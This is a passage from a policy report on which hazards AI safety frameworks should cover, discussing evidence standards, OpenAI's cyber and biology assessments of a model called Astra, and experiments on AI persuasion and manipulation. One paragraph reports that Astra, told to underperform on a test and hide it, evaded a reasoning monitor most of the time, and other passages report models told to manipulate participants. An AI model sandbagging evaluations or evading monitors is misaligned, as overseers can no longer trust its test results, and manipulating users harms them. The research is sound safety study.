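But developers seldom look for hazards that are not on their lists, and harms that build up through daily use are especially easy to miss. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why people overlook them. No single event draws attention to them. Their cause is hard to establish, since a lonely user may have been lonely before using the chatbot. They are also hard to measure, because researchers must first choose an outcome, a period and a comparison group. Testers can judge a single dangerous answer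 by reading it, but they may find nothing to object to in any one answer from a hundred evenings of reassurance.

This reply applies most strongly to OpenAI's requirement that hazards be measurable. The company tracks a hazard only if it can build or adopt a test for it. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific things the company can name and measure. The requirement makes sense for setting thresholds, which are useless without a test. It is a much worse way to decide which hazards to worry about, because whether a test exists depends partly on which hazards researchers have studied.

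Longer lists also leave out hazards. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that safety work led by large companies has addressed discrimination, toxic content, misuse and misinformation but neglected addiction and the loss of skills. Stelling and colleagues describe a developer that lists discrimination at scale and influence operations but omits, without explanation, loss of control and automated AI research. They gave it 10 per cent for justifying its exclusions.

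Besides the hazards it tracks, OpenAI keeps a set of "research categories", for which it develops threat models and tests without yet setting full thresholds. These include nuclear weapons and a model's ability to hide its capabilities during tests. Requiring developers to investigate a hazard at this level would take far less work than requiring them to test every model for it, and the hazard would still get some study. However, none of OpenAI's five research categories concerns political manipulation, discrimination or mental health.

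### How much power to give the regulator

Because Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a dangerous model, he also wants to limit that power to the four risks and protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An official who could block a model for harming "society" could use the power against a company whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers about the president. Anthropic suggests, among other safeguards, that the agency be allowed to act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own assessment of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum adds that countries broadly agree about the risks in frontier frameworks, whereas culture may affect how they see other risks.

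Academic critics share part of this concern. The Digital Services Act lists systemic risks without defining the term. Critics whose work Hacker and colleagues summarise warn that this leaves the meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining with the platforms, and one of them questions whether so much political discretion has a sufficient democratic basis.

A closed list, by contrast, goes out of date. Anthropic expects its list of four risks to need adjusting, but the yearly review it recommends would reconsider only which developers the law covers. In October 2026 the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft would never let the responsible department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would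 also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules, and Anthropic itself expects the field to change very rapidly.

A short list also leaves developers plenty of discretion, because they decide how to treat every hazard that is not on it. Lawmakers could instead require developers to assess and report on a long list of hazards but let the regulator block a model only for a few of them. The fear of censorship is mostly a fear that regulators will block models. Requiring a developer to publish a study of manipulation gives officials much less leverage, though a hostile regulator could still harass a company with repeated demands for information.

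### Five hazards, three tests

Applying Anthropic's tests to five hazards shows how much depends on the meaning of "severe".

| Hazard | Severe? | Hard to reverse? | Plausible soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon help for novices | Yes, on every definition above | Yes | Probably; experts dispute how much models help |
| Election manipulation | If damage to democracy counts | Partly | Disputed |
| Hiring discrimination | If many small losses add up | Disputed | Yes, but not only at the frontier |
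| Non-consensual sexual images | If harm to dignity counts | Yes | Already happening, also with older models |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Unknown | Unknown | Plausible, but cause unclear |

The dispute over bioweapons is rarely about values. People who question whether bioweapons belong on the list doubt that a model would enable a novice to make one, and laboratory trials can address that doubt. How strong the evidence should be is a separate question.

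Whether a safety framework should cover election manipulation depends on both facts and values. Whether models can shift enough votes is a factual question. Even if they can, the election kills nobody, and voters can choose again in four or five years, although by then the winner may have changed the courts or the voting rules. Someone who measures severity in deaths and dollars will leave the hazard out even if experiments show strong effects. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing specifically for persuasion, although its recent models had already risen to "medium" risk. OpenAI had found some ability to persuade, so it cannot have dropped the tests because it found none.

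Suppose a hiring model screens ten million applications from members of one ethnic group and lowers each applicant's chance of an interview by one percentage point. The group loses 100,000 interviews, and no applicant can prove that theirs was one of them. No experiment can settle whether 100,000 lost interviews are as bad as 50 deaths. Whether the harm can be reversed is partly a factual question. A developer can correct the model, but Hacker and colleagues argue that this does not undo the effects of having shut people out. The evidence is mixed on whether more advanced models are more biased. Training with feedback can reduce some explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that discrimination at scale is a systemic risk, largely because people use the most advanced models more widely and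 trust them more.

The facts are clearest for sexual images. Models make them, victims suffer, and copies survive after a platform deletes the original. Hacker and colleagues call the images that the chatbot Grok produced at scale on the social network X a nearly perfect example of a risk that arises when a model is built into a platform. More research would do little to settle whether a safety framework must address such images, because the answer depends on whether "severe" includes mass humiliation and whether frontier rules should cover something older models can also do.

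By contrast, little is known about emotional dependence. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions, and warn against treating every change in a user as harm. Long-term studies could show whether heavy use leaves people more isolated, but people would still disagree about an adult who knowingly prefers a chatbot's company.

If severity means deaths and financial losses, only bioweapons clearly pass all three of Anthropic's tests. If it also includes serious harm to rights, sexual images pass too, and hiring discrimination probably does. The other two tests exclude far fewer hazards.

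### Interests or convictions

Many critics think companies want short lists mainly out of self-interest. Each hazard on a list costs a company money, creates a written promise that a regulator can enforce, and may delay a release while competitors go ahead. The hazards that companies tend to leave out, such as discrimination and sexual images, are also the ones that already have identifiable victims who could sue. Regulators can gain from a longer list, which gives an agency a wider mandate and lets politicians answer public anger about the latest scandal. But governments can also want shorter lists. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues recall a workshop on the Code at which a participant defended lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. They also saw the weakening of the human rights provisions as a sign of corporate pressure.

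Anthropic's draft bill is the best recent test case because the company did not write it for the public. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim thought the bill read as if business interests had won out over safety. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a similar view and quotes the reply of Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law, that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted.

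The draft was weaker than the June proposal in one respect. Anthropic had suggested exploring licences for evaluators, but the draft let evaluators certify themselves. This change is consistent with self-interest, but also with an attempt to write something Congress might pass. Either way, it concerns how strict the rules are and reveals little about how many hazards they cover. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on automated AI research, a hazard for which Anthropic says it has met its own threshold. A company that only wanted to save money would have left that hazard out. But a rule that binds every large rival hurts a company less than a promise it keeps alone.

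Better evidence would come from cases where a company's stated criteria conflict with its financial interests. A company that follows its criteria will list a hazard that meets them even if it is expensive to address, and omit one that doesn't even if it is cheap to address. Comparing companies with different products would also help. A firm that sells coding tools to businesses loses little by listing emotional dependence, while a firm with a popular companion chatbot could lose a great deal. If lists vary with products in this way, companies' interests probably explain them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a minority of frameworks already cover discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation, so researchers could check what those developers sell.

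Timing is harder to interpret. OpenAI dropped its persuasion tests in the same revision that set out its five criteria, so the criteria may have led to the decision, or the company may have chosen the criteria to get that result. Internal records from before the decision could show which, but outsiders rarely see them. A similar test for regulators would be whether an agency ever removes a hazard from its list after evidence shows that the danger is small.

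## How much evidence a hazard needs before it is included

A developer and a regulator can read the same studies, agree on how likely a hazard is, and still disagree about whether a safety framework must address it. Both may be careful and honest but differ on how strong the evidence must be before someone is obliged to act. The right standard of evidence depends partly on the consequences of a mistake and who would bear them.

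### False alarms and misses

Anyone who draws up a list of hazards can include one that turns out not to be real (a false alarm) or leave out one that is (a miss). A false alarm uses up testers' time, may delay a useful model, and can lead to safeguards that block legitimate work. A miss allows harm that tests and safeguards would have prevented. Requiring less evidence leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both, but until it is available, whoever draws up the list has to choose a balance between them.

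Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) contains the classic argument. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should want far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

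Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. On this view, a testing institute could report a 5 per cent chance that a model enables some harm, and leave companies and regulators to argue about whether that is enough to include the hazard.

Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that this division of labour is hard to maintain, because scientists make choices with consequences long before they have a probability to report. In one of her cases, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous. Tests of AI models also produce borderline cases that someone has to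 classify.

### A rule with invented numbers

One simple rule sets the standard of evidence by comparing the cost of assessing a hazard with the loss that the assessment would avoid. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *L* the avoidable loss, and *C* the cost of the assessment, including any delay. Assessing the hazard is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

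Suppose, using invented figures, that assessing a hazard would cost a developer $10 million. If the harm happened, society would lose $2 billion, but only $50 million of that would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer will assess the hazard if the probability of harm is above 10/50, or 20 per cent. A regulator counts the whole $2 billion. It also puts the cost of assessment higher, at $20 million, because it includes its own supervision and what users lose while they wait for the model. Its threshold is 20/2,000, or 1 per cent.

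Suppose the developer and the regulator both conclude from the evidence that the probability is 5 per cent. The developer expects the assessment to save it $2.5 million, a quarter of what it would spend. The regulator expects the assessment to save society $100 million, five times the cost. They therefore disagree about whether the assessment is worthwhile, even though neither has misread the evidence.

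Self-interest explains the gap in this example. If the developer counted the full $2 billion, its threshold would be 0.5 per cent, lower than the regulator's. But a difference in values could produce the same gap. A public-spirited developer who thought an influence campaign did only $50 million of damage to a democracy would also set its threshold at 20 per cent. An outsider who saw only the decision could not tell whether self-interest or values lay behind it.

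### What would close the gap

Better evidence resolves the disagreement only if it moves the probability out of the range between the two thresholds. A study that tripled the estimate from 5 to 15 per cent would be an important finding, but the developer and the regulator would still disagree. Raising the estimate from 5 to 20 per cent would take a result almost five times as likely if the hazard is real as if it isn't, and lowering it from 5 to 1 per cent would take a result about five times as likely if the hazard isn't real as if it is.

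Cheaper tests would also help. If the developer's cost fell to $2.5 million, its threshold would drop to 5 per cent. The European Commission's Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which would spread the cost of a new test across several companies.

Liability makes the developer bear more of the loss. Its threshold would fall to 5 per cent if courts made it pay $200 million of the $2 billion, and would match the regulator's if they made it pay $1 billion. Liability lowers the threshold only if victims can prove that the model caused the harm and the company has enough money to pay. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, suggests linking developers' financial obligations to how accurately they classify the risks of their models. Developers would then have a reason to avoid rating a dangerous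 model as safe, a mistake that would otherwise mostly harm other people.

A regulator can impose a fine even if no harm has happened. At 5 per cent, the developer in the example would lose $7.5 million by doing the assessment, so a fine of $15 million would persuade it to do the assessment if it thought the regulator had a better than even chance of catching the omission. A fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for a single violation of its law, would be far too small. But once the expected fine exceeds $10 million, the developer will assess the hazard even if it is sure the danger is imaginary. Large fines therefore make companies follow the regulator's list, including any hazards that are not real.

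### Where the rule fails

The rule requires a probability, and for many hazards nobody has a good one. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. By contrast, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, want developers to quantify their uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and to update it as they learn. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would stop.

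A rough estimate of a hazard's probability can be enough to decide whether to include it. If everyone agrees that the probability is between 2 and 15 per cent, the regulator in the example should include the hazard and the developer has no financial reason to. A more precise estimate wouldn't change either decision. If they can only narrow the probability to between 0.1 and 30 per cent, neither can use the rule to decide.

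Very large losses make the threshold too low to test. If the possible loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and the cost is $10 million, the threshold is a probability of one in ten million, which no test can distinguish from one in a billion. Almost any catastrophe that someone can describe would then qualify, and developers would need another way to choose among them.

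Some harms are also hard to price. Kasirzadeh asks which principles should guide the valuation of human life in different parts of the world, how to count social disruption, and who has the authority to decide. Companies have an interest in the answers because a higher threshold for "catastrophic" could put a model in a lower risk class.

The rule also assumes that an assessment prevents the loss. If the tests and the safeguards that follow would prevent only half the loss, both thresholds double, to 40 per cent for the developer and 2 per cent for the regulator. The rule applies to one named hazard at a time, so it can't cover a danger nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they have failed to anticipate a dangerous capability and include it in their total risk.

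### Who has to prove what

If nobody can estimate a hazard's probability, a lot depends on whether the default is to leave it off the list until someone shows that it is real, or to include it until someone shows that it isn't.

The Code leans towards including a hazard when the evidence for it is incomplete. Its seventh recital recognises the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly when missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment of a systemic risk. The recital's practical consequence is fairly modest. When developers identify risks, they should extrapolate from current trends in research and in how many people use the models, so they can't ignore a danger just because today's model is too weak or too little used to cause it.

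The Code also requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words such as "moderate", as a range of percentages and euros, or in another suitable form. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin in case, for example, tests failed to bring out a model's full abilities or users get around its safeguards. Scrutiny must be proportionate to the risk, so precaution does not require testing for every risk equally thoroughly.

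Kasirzadeh describes a more demanding version of the principle, in which anyone who proposes a potentially very harmful action must show that it is safe. For the most capable models, this would mean more cautious thresholds, longer and more varied testing before deployment, and a gradual release in which each stage requires evidence of safety. This standard is workable for deciding whether to release a model with a known dangerous ability, but it would work badly for drawing up the list of hazards, because no developer can prove the absence of every harm a critic might imagine.

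The marginal risk standard counts only the danger that AI adds to existing technology. A developer can use it to measure a hazard, as OpenAI does in its comparison with the tools of 2021, and still be cautious when the added danger is uncertain. The standard can also be a reason to delay new rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. That puts the burden of proof on the regulator, and the burden is hard to meet because any forecast of what future models will add is partly speculation.

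Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma favours neither side, and their report deliberately recommends no policy, but one of its findings weakens the case for waiting. Reliable testing before release has become harder because models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. Conclusive evidence may therefore not become easier to collect with time.

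*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) goes further and argues that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Testers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but may overlook subtler bias in how it describes the group's members. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

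Companies have a legal reason to avoid studying hazards. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against describing dangers in internal documents, because an opposing lawyer could use them in court. A developer that never studies a hazard has no such documents to hand over. Unless the law requires an assessment, waiting for evidence may mean relying on developers who are best placed to produce it but would prefer not to have it.

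Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to require registration, risk assessments and incident reports straight away, because these produce the missing information at a fairly low cost.

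The distinction between procedural and substantive requirements is useful for safety frameworks, but adding a hazard can involve both. At first the developer only has to assess the hazard, which is a procedural requirement. If the framework also sets a threshold that can block a release, the requirement becomes substantive. That is a reason to keep a long list of hazards to study and a short list of hazards that can block a release, since a hazard needs much stronger evidence to be on the short list.

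The argument is less helpful for choosing which hazards to study. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures and deliberately make them independent of any particular risk. One measure requires an internal risk assessment but doesn't specify whether it must cover manipulation. Casper and colleagues also describe the harm from some unintended paperwork as "practically negligible". That seems right for registering a model, but much less so for studying a hazard that nobody can yet test well.

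California has moved towards accepting more kinds of evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They supported evidence-based policy but counted modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as past harms. They pointed out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. Most of their recommendations concerned transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which Casper and colleagues would class as process regulation.

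People do not always apply the same standard of evidence to every hazard. Members of Congress opposed SB 1047 because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, made much the same argument against rules on discrimination, saying there had been no "massive evidence" of it. Anyone who accepts forecasts and laboratory proxies as evidence about bioweapons, but wants documented victims before acting on discrimination, should explain the difference, as should anyone who demands proof of catastrophic risks but not of social ones. Severity could explain the first position, since the rule allows weaker evidence for a larger loss.

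### How OpenAI handles doubt

OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

OpenAI applied this approach to cyberattacks in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. While still assessing the model, OpenAI immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, further tests had convinced it that Astra was at that level. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release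 for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

If Astra had been less capable, those precautions would have wasted some weeks of work. Waiting for certainty could have left weaker security around a model that can break into well-protected systems. The later evidence still required judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack on it. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

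Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, which complicates the tests for biological weapons because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get what it calls a conservative upper bound. Four tests measure whether Astra can help a novice with laboratory work, and OpenAI compares the results with thresholds based on human experts' performance.

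| Test | Original score | Score with refusals counted as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, 322 questions | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab procedures, 108 questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures, 156 questions | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

How refusals were counted changed the result of only one test, on hands-on knowledge. The percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, and the difference is the 16 questions Astra refused. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its own scores. By that method Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, and would still have passed.

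With three of the four tests above their thresholds, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It added that laboratory studies with novices might eventually change this classification. Two of the tests would have been above their thresholds even without the adjustment, so the decision probably did not depend on it.

If refusals count as successes, a model that refused every question would score 100 per cent. OpenAI found that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the large jumps in some adjusted scores mostly to Astra's safety training. Safety training can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. For the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Running this version on the 60 questions about hands-on knowledge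 would show how many of the 16 it could answer.

Martino Lena describes the treatment of refusals as a choice about "which error to prefer", like the pathologists' choice about borderline slides. She considers the choice defensible, but notes that the system card does not distinguish it from a technical decision. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them.

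Low scores have also become less reliable evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would do this without being told to, but OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

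OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when it could not rule out a danger from cyberattacks. It has no threshold for nuclear weapons, so the same kind of uncertainty about them triggers no response.

OpenAI's better reason for this is that there are physical obstacles to building a weapon, which suggests that the probability is low. Its other reason, that studying the question fully requires classified access, suggests only that OpenAI doesn't know the probability. OpenAI could study part of the question without that access, since the Code's examples of testing methods include proxy evaluations for classified materials, in which testers use stand-ins for the secret content.

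Anthropic once gave a similar reason for leaving out persuasion. In the March 2025 version of its policy, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but thought the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding did not justify the omission, but that a well-supported estimate putting the risk of catastrophe below some stated percentage would have. Researchers have since run experiments on manipulation that could inform such an estimate.

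## Experiments on manipulation and what they have changed

Manipulation is a good test of whether experiments can settle a disagreement about which hazards a safety framework must address. Companies and the EU have openly disagreed about manipulation since 2025. Over the same period, researchers have measured how well AI models change people's minds, in studies with a total of about 100,000 participants.

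### Off the list and back on it

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer assess models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, for instance to help swing an election. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

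OpenAI gave its reasons for removing persuasion in the framework itself. It thought many of the problems needed societal solutions, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. It also said that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", with harm that is either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not discuss each of the five criteria, but it referred to its definition of severe harm, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Mowshowitz found the argument entirely unpersuasive. He also cited a response from OpenAI's own model o3, which described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended putting persuasion back.

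In July 2025 the EU's Code made harmful manipulation one of the four hazards that every signatory must assess. Google DeepMind added a capability level for it in September. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the new level as an application of the company's own research on how AI manipulates people, and did not mention the Code.

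Google DeepMind argues against very expensive protection for a model capable of harmful manipulation, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's last criterion for covering a hazard, slow, reparable harm is a reason to leave the hazard out altogether, whereas Google DeepMind treats it as a reason to keep the hazard but spend less on security. When Google DeepMind added a lower set of levels in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner, it did not create one for manipulation.

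OpenAI partly brought manipulation back in its compliance document of May 2026. It sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

OpenAI dropped persuasion before the first of the large studies appeared, then listed it again in a document it wrote to meet legal requirements. The research may have influenced that reversal, but the legal duty is a simpler explanation. Research may also have influenced Google DeepMind, but most of the published evidence came after the company added the capability level, with its main experiments appearing six months later.

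### How far a conversation moves opinion

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, opinions moved by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

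Giving the models personal information made them less than half a point more persuasive, although many people had worried that AI would tailor its arguments to each person. Model size had only a moderate effect, with a predicted gain of 1.6 points for ten times as much computing power in training. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training they received after the main phase were 3.5 points apart. The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values.

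One result bears on whether frameworks for frontier models should cover manipulation. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from the summer of 2024. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need the newest model, although the model that chose the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system could not have run on a laptop.

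Elections are a harder test of persuasion because people hold firmer views about candidates than about most policies. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 5,800 people took part, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, e-mc2.gr's commentary on both 2025 studies. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. PsyPost reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points on a less partisan question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. It also reports that the chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

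Neither study compared the models with skilled people, which matters for OpenAI's "net new" criterion. If a good canvasser does just as well, AI adds only speed and lower cost. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Models and several groups of human persuaders held text conversations with people who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research.

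| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI. Its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It also made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters.

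A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. A campaign would struggle to find enough canvassers for a million such conversations at any price, whereas a model can hold them all at once. This makes it hard to argue that AI persuasion only repeats what people could do in 2021 at the same scale and cost.

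### Manipulation in the narrower sense

All of these studies measured persuasion, much of which is harmless. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) explains that Google DeepMind distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices.

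*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies that tried to measure manipulation itself. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India and tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants stated a view, learned more about the subject, stated their view again and then had a chance to act on it, often by giving up part of their pay.

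The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of roughly equal size. The control group turned over cards with short, one-sided written arguments. A second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as persuading them to support a policy, but had instructions not to deceive them. For the third group, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. Comparing these two groups with the control group measures how much more persuasive a conversation with the model is than one-sided text.

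The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who at first leaned against the option that the cards or the model promoted.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
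| Investment: staked a bonus on the chosen strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Public policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The biggest effect was on people who already leaned towards the promoted investment. With the cards, 99 of them became much more convinced and 489 did not, compared with 316 and 328 with the model instructed to manipulate. The odds of becoming much more convinced were therefore about 0.20 with the cards and 0.96 with the model, an odds ratio of 4.76. The ratio was 1.46 for public policy and 1.04, effectively no difference, for health. Where participants' own money was involved, only the investment results were statistically significant.

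Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a model's success at manipulation in one subject does not predict its success in another, so a developer that tested only political persuasion could miss a serious problem with financial advice. The difference between subjects may come partly from the experiment's design. The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group and were unusually convincing, which left the model less to add. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. Results from India also differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

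The manipulative techniques often did little to make the model more persuasive, which is awkward for anyone who wants to regulate manipulation. The researchers used another AI model to look for eight techniques in the conversations about public policy, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, and blaming out-groups with more. These correlations are tentative, partly because the AI judge matched human labels in only 57 per cent of a set of difficult cases.

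The studies of political persuasion make it even harder to separate rational persuasion from manipulation. Supplying facts counts as rational persuasion if the facts are true, but the most persuasive set-ups in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues produced inaccurate claims about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Participants in the 2026 experiments hardly noticed the errors, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied.

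A model that writes long arguments and gets a third of its facts wrong can leave many people with false beliefs, even if it uses no psychological trick. Google DeepMind's definition emphasises deliberately bypassing someone's judgement, and it is unclear whether carelessness about facts would qualify. The Code refers to strategic distortion, which might cover a campaign that knowingly used such a model. More experiments could show how often people are misled in this way, but someone would still have to decide whether to call it manipulation.

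### From a changed mind to a large-scale harm

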